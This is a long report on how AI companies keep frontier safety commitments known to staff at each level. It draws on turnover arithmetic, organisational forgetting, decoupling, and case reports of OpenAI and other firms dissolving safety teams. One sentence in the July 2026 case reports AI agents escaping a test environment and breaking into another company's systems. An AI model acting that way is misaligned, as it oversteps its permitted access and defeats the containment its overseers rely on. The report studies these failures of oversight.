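# Keeping AI safety commitments known at every level of a company

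## What AI companies have promised, and who has to know it

A safety commitment is a company's stated promise to do something, or to refrain from something, to limit the risks of its AI systems. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as "frontier" models, have made many such promises. They have promised to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to protect it from theft, and to withhold it if the tests find such abilities and no safeguard seems adequate. Because a company acts through its employees, it will keep these promises only if someone there remembers them when they are inconvenient.

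The more detailed promises are mostly in safety frameworks, published company policies on severe AI risks covering how the company assesses them, what must happen when a model reaches a set threshold, and who decides. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists several more names for essentially the same kind of document. The thresholds usually concern what a model can do. OpenAI, for instance, rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

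### How the frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first version of its policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France the following February. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. In the fourth, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. The sixth, which is closer to the subject of this report, obliges them to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to keeping the other promises.

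Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six signatories that had published no framework and two partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The most recent count covers only nine leading developers, which the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, and its panel of experts graded in July 2026 for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. The institute told the other four, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, to publish one. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai) had promised to do so in Seoul two years before.

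Some of these commitments are no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for something similar from companies that sign it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the California law has already inspired comparable schemes in New York and Illinois. Companies are also still making voluntary promises. In September 2026 six American companies signed a White House accord on their internal arrangements. It covers controls to monitor models, oversight staff with enough power to act, and a board-level committee to review progress reports on those controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the accord had no enforcement mechanism. The deadlines followed in December. LaCasse's *UK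 secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* gives them as 31 December for internal safety teams and outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and review committees.

The promises also change. METR's *Published company policies* counts nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them issued between February and May 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its policy. An Anthropic employee who studied the policy carefully in 2025 and never looked again would now think the company's promise is stronger than it is.

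### One promise on a launch day

A company might promise not to release a model until tests for dangerous capabilities are finished and reviewed. These tests check whether the model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. This promise is invented and simpler than most real ones, but similar commitments are common. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine have rules on when tests must happen and nine have conditions for halting a release.

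Suppose a company bound by this promise plans to launch a model on a Thursday. The testers finished the previous Friday, and the reviewers signed their report on Tuesday afternoon. That night, an engineer retrained the model slightly because it kept refusing harmless questions. The retrained version is now in the release queue, and nobody has tested it.

The engineer is the only person who can see the problem. To act on it, she needs to know that the promise exists and that her company's rules count a retrained model as untested, which may well be in a definition on page nine of the policy. She also needs a name or a channel she can use at eight in the morning. If she thinks the tests are the testers' business, she will say nothing, and everyone above her will act in good faith on a test report about a different model.

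Her message reaches the product manager, who manages the schedule. He has to know that finishing the model and reviewing it are separate steps, that review takes a couple of working days, and that late retraining restarts both. Most of this would have helped him three weeks earlier, when he picked the Thursday. On the morning itself, he also needs to know that, under the promise, the reviewers must judge whether the change matters. Customers are waiting and journalists have the announcement, so it would be easy for him to decide that the change was too small to matter. He might be right, but a manager who doesn't know that this decision is the reviewers' will make it himself without feeling that he has broken the promise.

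The executive, who can stop the launch, must know that the promise binds her too, who the reviewers are, and whether anyone may grant an exception. The last point is not always simple at real companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leadership can override it, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants removed. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' consent. An executive who has never asked about exceptions will have to work out the answer when the decision is due, probably in a room full of people who want to launch.

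The board is not in that room, so directors need to know beforehand that the company has made this promise in public and that keeping it will sometimes delay a launch. After each release, they need to ask whether the tests covered the version that shipped. If they tie the executive's bonus to the Thursday launch and never ask about the tests, she will conclude that the promise matters little to them.

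Four levels of the company matter here: the board, executives, middle managers, and engineers and researchers. They need different things, because engineers have the facts, executives have the authority, and managers sit between them with schedules to protect. Sending all four the same PDF would help less than one might hope, partly because companies write their frameworks in the first person plural. In the passages METR quotes, Meta promises that if a model reaches the critical threshold and nothing will mitigate the risk, "we will stop development", which leaves employees to work out who "we" is. Amazon's passage at least names a group, saying that "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

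### What counts as awareness

From here on, awareness means three things: knowing that a commitment exists, what it requires in one's own job, and where to raise a doubt. A person can easily have the first without the others. The engineer might have read the company's blog post about its framework and still not know that it applied to her work on Tuesday night. Or she might understand the retraining rule but have nobody to contact if she was unsure how it applied.

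Awareness of a safety commitment is easily confused with agreement. Suppose an executive thinks the dangerous-capability tests are just for show and says so at every planning meeting. She still knows what the rule requires of her, and she holds the launch while arguing that the company should rewrite the policy. A young researcher at the same company cares more about catastrophic risk than anyone else there but has never heard of the review step. The researcher would score higher than the executive on a survey question like "Do you support our safety commitments?", but the executive is more useful on launch day.

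A company can comply with a commitment that its staff don't know about. Suppose its release software refuses to ship any model whose digital fingerprint doesn't match the one on the signed review. When the software blocks a launch, the company has kept its promise, though possibly nobody present knows there was one. This is a good arrangement, arguably better than relying on memory, but it can fail if somebody with administrator rights mistakes the block for a bug and switches the check off, or if a partner company receives the model by a route without the check. People who know why the check exists protect against such failures. Awareness doesn't guarantee compliance either, since a manager may know the rule exactly and break it. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between a firm's formal policy and its daily work, in which the policy no longer governs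 the work.

Awareness is hardest to distinguish from safety culture, the shared values and habits that decide how a firm treats safety when it conflicts with other aims. Engineers at two companies might know the framework equally well. At the first, an engineer who reports the retrained model is thanked, and the launch is rescheduled. At the second, she is thanked but then removed from the launch team. Awareness at the two companies may not stay equal for long, because people stop learning rules that they are punished for applying. The opposite also happens, when everyone at a company would gladly wait a week for the tests but no one knows that retraining makes them necessary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy written purely as an illustration, makes a similar distinction by listing defining responsibilities and promoting a healthy risk culture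 as separate items. Researchers who want to measure culture often settle for surveying safety climate, which is what staff believe about the priority their managers really give to safety.

### Keepers and owners

In many firms, the launch-day problem has an informal solution. For example, a policy team member who helped write the testing rule may come to every launch meeting, invited or not, and always ask which version the reviewers signed. She is a keeper, a person who in practice remembers a commitment and presses others to honour it. No organisation chart shows keepers. An owner is the named person who answers for carrying out a commitment, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duty is to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the company designs and implements its policy effectively (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Of the twelve companies that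 Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic documented such a post in detail.

One person can be both the owner and the keeper of a commitment, and that is probably the easiest case. But an owner may have many other duties, while the job of remembering the commitment falls to someone much more junior. The sixth paragraph of the Seoul commitments gives a company owners by calling for assigned roles and responsibilities, but it can't guarantee that any owner will ask whether the commitments are being kept.

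Key-person dependence is the state in which a commitment would lapse if one or a few keepers left or lost influence. For example, if the policy team member who usually asks which version the reviewers signed went on leave for two months, with nobody told to cover for her, would anyone ask at the next launch? The usual proposal for reducing this dependence is distributed responsibility, which gives people in many teams and levels defined safety duties. A long-standing worry about this proposal is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to act less when others could also act. If six people may ask about the signed version, each can assume that another already has.

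### The kinds of evidence

Much of the best evidence on how often any of this happens, and on what helps, comes from other industries. Findings about pilots or nurses may not carry over to people who train language models.

Theories of organisation explain why a promise might fade and what to look for, but not how often this happens. Case reports about AI companies cover the right firms, but they reach the public mostly when something has gone wrong, and often through people with a grievance or a reputation to protect. Official accident inquiries go much deeper, since investigators can often compel testimony and read internal messages. However, they are carried out with hindsight. Investigators will find ignored warnings after a disaster, but nobody holds an inquiry into similar firms that ignored the same warnings and had no disaster.

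Policy documents are the easiest evidence to check but the furthest removed from what staff do. Stelling and colleagues list as their study's first limitation that a company may do more or less than its documents commit it to. Staff surveys get closer to what people know, but they usually record what people say they know, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Of these kinds of evidence, only field trials are designed to show that a remedy caused an improvement. In these trials, researchers give training or reminders to some groups and not to others, then compare them. The trials tend to be short and to measure what is easy to count, such as quiz scores a few weeks later, rather than what engineers do at work a year after the course, which matters more.

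## Theory: why commitments fade when a few people carry them

A company can stop keeping a promise without anyone deciding to break it. Long before there were AI companies, organisational researchers worked out several ways this might happen, mostly by studying schools, shipyards and industrial plants. Their explanations are staff turnover, lost experience, policies that never governed the work, and slow drift under pressure. Another explanation, based on simple arithmetic, is the loss of the few people who carry a commitment. A blunter explanation is that companies remember their promises but drop them when they become expensive.

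### Turnover and growth

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff on the day it announces its testing promise. Each year 15% of them leave, and the company hires enough people to grow by 60%. (The figures are invented.) A year later it employs 1,600 people, 850 of whom were there for the announcement. After two years it employs 2,560, and only about 720 of them, or 28%, were there. After t years, the share of staff who were there for the announcement is ((1 − a) / (1 + g))^t, where a is the yearly rate of leaving and g is the yearly growth rate.

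Growth lowers the share more than departures do. If nobody had left, the share would still have fallen to 39%, whereas with the same departures and no growth it would be 72%. So a company that keeps nearly all its staff can still end up with mostly people who arrived after the promise. The calculation assumes veterans and newcomers are equally likely to leave. If newcomers leave faster, the true share is somewhat above 28%.

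Newcomers can learn about a promise they didn't witness. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, Harrison and Carroll simulated how culture passes through a firm by modelling hiring, turnover and socialisation, meaning the way newcomers pick up what the firm expects. Even in a crude version of this model, turnover wears a commitment away only when newcomers learn it less reliably than their predecessors did. If 90% of the original staff know the testing promise but only 30% of newcomers learn it, 47% of the company knows it after two years. If 90% of newcomers learn it, the figure stays at 90% however fast the company grows.

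Levitt and March (1988) give a further reason to doubt that turnover matters much. They argue that organisations store the lessons of experience in routines, such as forms, rules, procedures and technologies, and that routines are "capable of surviving considerable turnover in individual actors". For example, release software that refuses any model without a signed review would work the same way if every engineer had joined last month. This is a good objection for commitments that come up at every launch, but a weaker one for a promise to halt development at some critical threshold, because a company may never have written the procedure or may go years without using it. Staff can also keep following a routine after they have lost the reason for it. They might still attach a signed review to every release when nobody left knows that retraining makes the review void.

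### Losing the keepers

In many companies most staff never had to remember the commitment, because a keeper did it for them. The risk that it is forgotten then depends on a handful of people. A keeper counts as lost when she leaves, moves to other work or can no longer get colleagues to listen. If this happens to each keeper with probability q in any year, she is still in place after t years with probability (1 − q)^t and lost with probability 1 − (1 − q)^t. If the company has k keepers and loses them independently, the chance that none is left after t years is (1 − (1 − q)^t)^k.

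With q at 0.25 and t at two years, a company with one keeper has a 44% chance of ending up with none, and a company with five has a 1.6% chance. The 1.6% figure holds only if keepers leave independently, but they often sit in the same team, report to the same executive and care about the same things, so one dispute or reorganisation can remove them all. If there is a 20% chance of such an event over the two years, the risk with five keepers is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.016, or about 21%.

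| Keepers at the start | None left after two years, independent losses | The same, with a 20% chance of losing all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% |
| 3 | 8% | 27% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 20% |

Once about three people carry a commitment, adding more of the same kind hardly helps. Having them report to different executives probably would help, because a single event would be less likely to affect them all.

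The formula also leaves out replacement, though companies replace people all the time. If a trained successor took over after four departures in five, a lone keeper's yearly risk would drop to 5%, and the two-year figure, excluding the shared event, from 44% to about 10%. But companies are better at replacing owners than keepers, because an owner's departure leaves a vacancy on the organisation chart, while the only sign of a keeper's departure may be that nobody asks a certain question at the next launch meeting.

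A more worrying assumption is that one surviving keeper is enough. That may be true if she attends every launch meeting and hears about every late change. But if the commitment needs somebody to press for it at each of the company's four levels, and each level has one keeper, the same yearly risk gives a 90% chance that at least one level has no keeper after two years. The formula also leaves out diffusion of responsibility among the keepers who remain.

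### Organisational forgetting

Economists who have tried to measure how quickly organisations lose what they know began with factories, where practice visibly lowers costs. Estimates by T. P. Wright in 1936 led engineers to a rule of thumb that the inputs needed to build an aircraft fall by 20% each time the total number built doubles. Under this rule, an aircraft finished ten years ago adds as much to a firm's experience as one finished last month.

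Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in 1990, in a study of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They let a yard's experience shrink by a fixed proportion every month:

E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + n(t − 1)

Here E is the stock of experience, n is the number of units built in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the yard forgets nothing. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes the writer Hidalgo, who puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year, which is hard to believe unless most of the workforce had left.

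In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard applied the same equation to the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. The labour needed per aircraft fell steadily until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. It then rose again, which a pure learning curve can't explain. Output had varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and falling output usually meant layoffs. Adding one parameter for forgetting reduced the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. Benkard's preferred estimate of δ was 0.96, so 61% of experience would survive a year without production.

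Benkard suggests that part of the reason was a union contract that gave senior workers a claim on better jobs as they opened up. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar positions. Even if all ten stayed at Lockheed, the company would lose some of its knowledge of how to build aircraft. An AI company that reshuffles its teams every few months could lose knowledge of its review procedures in the same way, while reporting low turnover.

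Later researchers have disputed both sets of estimates. Thompson (*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, 2007) rebuilt the shipyard data from the US National Archives and found much smaller losses, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month. For the TriStar, Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?* (2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the production model and found that forgetting explained much less. They had no Lockheed figures on parts shortages and used a stand-in, so their case is stronger for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, for which they had detailed data.

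Their evidence on strikes is more relevant to safety commitments. During a strike, assembly workers stop practising, while supervisors and managers take their places on the line. Costs at both manufacturers rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. Kleiner and his co-authors conclude that individual workers had forgotten a little, but the organisation had kept the knowledge because its managers still knew how to build the aircraft. If they are right, knowledge held at two levels of a firm can survive the temporary absence of one.

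Benkard's data could not separate individual forgetting from the effect of people leaving. Brachet and David (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two using records from ambulance companies and their staff. They found both effects, and turnover did twice as much damage as the decay of skills among those who stayed.

None of these researchers measured whether anyone remembered a promise, so their rates shouldn't be applied to AI companies. The equation can still help identify which commitments are most at risk of being forgotten. At Benkard's rate, a company that didn't use a procedure for three years would retain 23% of its original experience with it, and companies hope not to use their procedures for halting a release or pausing development. AI companies also revise their safety frameworks, and frequent revision could make this loss worse. Benkard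 estimated that only about 70% of production tasks carried over between two versions of the same airliner. Lockheed's accountants could see when workers lost experience because each aircraft cost more. The loss is harder to notice at an AI company, where forgetting how to run a release review makes launches faster.

### Decoupling

The commitments discussed so far governed the work at one time. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how an organisation can adopt a policy that never governs its work.

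Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations gain legitimacy and resources by adopting the departments, policies and procedures that governments, professions and the public expect, whether or not these improve their work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and following them takes time. Enforcing them closely would mostly produce a record of how often the work departs from them, so managers let daily work diverge from the formal structure. They keep goals vague, leave difficult matters to professionals and treat inspection as a formality. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals describe their job as treating patients, which is easier to demonstrate than curing them.

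This can happen without cynicism. Meyer and Rowan say such organisations run on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes everyone else is doing their job properly. In the launch-day example, the executive assumes the reviewers saw the final model, and the reviewers assume someone would have told them if it had changed. Nobody checks, partly because checking would imply distrust.

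Meyer and Rowan also describe keepers, though they don't use the word. They observe that committed staff work informally to keep things running and avoid public embarrassment. The policy team member who comes uninvited to launch meetings is doing this. While she is there, the formal policy appears to work, so managers have little reason to build a more durable process. When she leaves, the policy lapses because the company never connected it to its releases, although her departure looks like the cause.

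Safety frameworks seem prone to decoupling. Governments asked for them at a summit, companies published documents with many of the same elements, and outsiders can read those documents far more easily than they can inspect the work. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where output is hard to judge, and they named research and development units among their examples. Customers can tell within an hour whether a new model writes good code, but not whether its developer properly tested if it could help someone make biological weapons.

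On the other hand, Meyer and Rowan based their argument largely on schools and hospitals, which can survive for a long time on reputation. They expected closer links between policy and practice in firms whose output customers can evaluate. Banks and governments that buy a company's models may ask detailed questions about its safety tests. The theory is also too easy to confirm, because every organisation has some gap between its rules and its work. To support it, researchers would have to show that the gap is wider where a policy exists mainly for outsiders, for instance by comparing promises made at summits with rules that the same company's engineers wrote for themselves.

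When decoupling is the problem, teaching staff the policy won't be enough. An engineer may learn in training that a retrained model counts as untested, then find that the release schedule leaves no time for a second review.

### Drift under pressure

People can gradually stop following rules that they followed at first. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured people at work as moving within a space whose three edges are economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. They have considerable freedom within that space to try small variations in how they do things, and they tend to keep those that save effort. Managers meanwhile press for lower costs. Together, these pressures push the work away from economic failure and overwork, and so towards the edge where it becomes unsafe.

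People notice when money is short or the hours are too long. They may not notice that they are getting close to the safety boundary, partly because a well-designed hazardous system has several defences, and breaching one of them usually has no visible effect. Testers at an AI company might drop a slow test because the reviewers will look at the results anyway. The reviewers might shorten their reading because the testers are careful, and an engineer might retrain late because the company monitors models after release. Each decision is reasonable if the other defences are sound, but none of these people can know whether they are. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for ship design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the crew's work had each separately saved time or money.

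The number of levels also matters in this account. Executives state their aims in general terms, and each level below has to choose among several ways of applying them to its own work. "We test before release" has one meaning in the boardroom and perhaps a dozen by the time it reaches the people who build and retrain the model. Under cost pressure, people will tend to choose the cheapest one. Accident researchers describe a related process, "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard as normal.

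Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could counter the pressure only while they lasted, because the pressure never stops. He didn't expect much from wider safety margins, since people adapt to them and use them up. He put more hope in identifying the boundaries explicitly, showing them to the people doing the work, and letting those people learn to cope at the boundaries. For the retrained model, that might mean a warning in the release queue that the reviewers have not signed this version.

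*Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) dismisses drift as "a mystifying construct" that neglects engineering design, democratic participation and economic drivers. The complaint about economics seems unfair to Rasmussen, whose account depends on cost pressure. A bigger problem is the hindsight in the accident inquiries he drew on, such as those into Bhopal and Chernobyl. A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift he described, which supports the logic of his account but doesn't show that real firms behave this way.

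The Liberty shipyards provide a little evidence that doesn't start from an accident. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found from records of vessel quality that part of the yards' famous rise in productivity came from letting quality fall. The yards were under wartime pressure to build ships quickly, so they may be an extreme case. Still, anyone who looked only at output per worker would have mistaken some corner-cutting for learning.

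### Forgotten or overruled

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht would probably find much of this too charitable. In July 2024 they predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a frontier model costs billions, and that the investors and computing providers who supply the money won't tolerate promises that limit returns. Even a company founded for safety must therefore act much like any other to stay at the frontier. On this view, managers know exactly what the company promised but break those promises under financial pressure.

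Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives several cases that fit the prediction, the clearest being Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The pledge hadn't been forgotten, since one of the policy's designers was still there and explaining why it had to change.

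In two other cases, companies seem to have overruled a commitment rather than forgotten it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity and acknowledged, in the safety report published with the model, that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the threshold didn't apply to coding models.

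Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored far higher on a reasoning benchmark, and its framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of an older model covered the update, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. Google may have been evasive, or the company may be so large that the spokesperson didn't know what the testers had done.

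These cases are decent evidence that companies overrule their commitments, but they come from a group that looks for such conflicts. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It compares published policies with public releases, then asks the company to explain. By the time a company replies, someone there has looked up the rule, so xAI's argument about coding models may have persuaded people before the launch, or someone may have thought of it afterwards. The group would also miss a lapse such as the late retraining, because from outside the model would look like one the reviewers had approved.

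Internal records from before the decision would be better evidence. If managers overruled a commitment, the records should show that someone raised it, perhaps in a request for an exception or a message from a reviewer who lost the argument. If they forgot it, the records won't mention it, and the people involved will be surprised when somebody reads them the rule. But a lack of records doesn't prove that they forgot, because a manager who means to break a promise may prefer not to put it in writing.

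Looking at which promises lapse, and when, would also help distinguish forgetting from overruling. Forgetting should affect promises that are easy to keep as well as demanding ones, and it should get worse after departures, rapid hiring or a long period in which a promise isn't used. Overruling should mostly affect promises that take money or time to keep, and it should follow competitors' releases. If a company stops filing a one-page summary after the person who wrote it leaves, it has probably forgotten the promise. If it skips a three-week test in the month that a rival launches, and the staff can recite the rule they broke, it has overruled the promise.

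A company could test whether lack of awareness is part of the problem by choosing half of its launches at random and privately telling the product manager, when he sets the date, what the testing promise requires. If those launches comply more often than the rest, lack of awareness was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the managers already knew, or couldn't act on what they knew. The reminder has to be private because copying the board would also make the promise riskier to ignore, which might raise compliance by itself.

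The answer will often be some of both, since each makes the other more likely. Suppose an executive knowingly waives the tests for two urgent launches. Engineers who joined that year will learn that the tests are optional, and at the next launch nobody will raise them. Forgetting can also make a promise easier to break deliberately. An executive who wants to break a promise that 2,500 employees know about has to expect objections, and perhaps resignations or a call to a journalist. If only three people remember it, she can expect little more than an awkward meeting with them.

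## Case reports: what happened when safety staff left or teams were dissolved

Between March 2023 and February 2026, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed five teams that worked on the safety, ethics or social effects of AI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported a sixth closure, which OpenAI denies. Closing a team doesn't by itself break a promise, because the company may give the same people the same duties elsewhere, or the team may never have been responsible for keeping a promise. The important facts in each case are therefore what the company had promised, who was keeping the promise, and what happened to it afterwards.

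### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product staff apply the company's published responsible AI principles to what they were building. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the rest. Former members told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and not know how they applied. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules, but it had lost some of the people who explained the principles to engineers.

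Microsoft responded that it had been adding responsible-AI staff within its product teams. If so, those staff may have taken over explaining the company's principles to engineers. To find out, someone would have had to ask product engineers before and after the layoffs what the principles required of them.

The Information reported that Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Since these people stayed at Meta, their knowledge could have stayed too, although firms can also lose knowledge by moving people around, as happened on the TriStar assembly line.

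### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, which Lawfare says was not a trivial commitment because computing is the company's main expense.

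OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, without clearly saying when the team would receive it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company had 100 units of compute that July and doubled its stock every year. If the team received 20 units at once and kept them, its share of the company's compute would fall from 20% to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. If the company handed over the 20 units in equal yearly portions, the team would start with five. Leaders could also have put off nearly all of it until the fourth year without clearly breaking the promise. A manager deciding whether to approve the team's request for more chips could therefore have known the exact wording of the pledge without knowing what it required at that point.

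Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that its compute never came close to 20%. Leike's public account is more limited but agrees with theirs. After resigning that month, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024) and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once.

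By these accounts, the pledge was already failing while its two keepers were still in their jobs and asking for the compute, so keeping it depended on more than their being there. Sutskever may have lost much of his influence by then, because he had joined the board's vote to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and lost his own board seat when Altman returned. Even so, the leaders who refused the requests knew that someone was asking for the compute.

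A writer in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a company short of chips might underfund a team whose work it values. Altman publicly replied that Leike was right, that there was much more to do, and that OpenAI was committed to doing it.

More people left over the following months. John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work, followed Leike to Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, left in November. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of AGI (AI that can do most human work) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He was counting partly from outside, and he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Still, these losses look more like the shared event in the keeper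 calculation than like independent departures. A company with two dozen keepers can lose many of them in half a year if they all object to the same thing.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's next two closures are harder to connect to a promise. Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which worked on policies to help the company and society at large, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He left in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, but also that he could be "more effective externally". OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its members. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that she gave his departure and the end of the team as reasons. She had been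 at OpenAI for almost three and a half years, according to her message to colleagues, quoted in Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*.

One resignation therefore ended the AGI Readiness team, which led to another resignation. This is key-person dependence. OpenAI lost people whose job was to ask whether it was ready for AGI, but under the definitions used here it didn't break a safety commitment, because it had made no public promise about the team that anyone could later check.

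OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. According to TechCrunch, the team's job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI reassigned the seven members and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", with no team and no operational authority over safety. The same article counts this as the second alignment team OpenAI had eliminated, which is misleading because Superalignment did technical research and Mission Alignment mostly did communication. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation. Achiam left the company in July.

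Closing the seven-person team might have made no difference to what OpenAI's engineers knew about the company's commitments. Staff must have heard about those commitments in other ways too, and an employee who can recite the mission may know nothing about the rules for testing a retrained model. A short quiz in January and again in June would have given some idea of whether engineers' knowledge had changed.

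### The reorganisation of July 2026

Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems at OpenAI since Weng left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that he left in July 2026 and that the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The post went to Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. WIRED also quoted a statement that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

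OpenAI had now filled the top safety job, or some version of it, after each departure since 2024. This fits the earlier suggestion that companies replace owners more reliably than keepers. The merger changed the owner's other duties. Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so she can schedule time for tests before anyone announces a launch date, but she is also responsible if the launch is delayed. One company's reorganisation is not enough evidence to tell whether safety duties work better in one team or spread across many.

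The disputed case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, the main work that the company's Preparedness Framework calls for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin commented that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

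"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. They all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to her article and admitted that she should have asked for comment before publishing. As of that update, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

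The Financial Times's sources and the spokesperson agree that separate leaders handle the separate subjects. They disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still make up a team, though they may have been describing the same organisation chart. The arrangement would work for an engineer worried about a model's hacking abilities if she knew who led the cybersecurity work. A worry that spans two subjects is harder to handle, and Jain's role matters most in those cases. OpenAI had not publicly named Jain as the person in charge of this work until it had to answer the story.

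### The Astra delay

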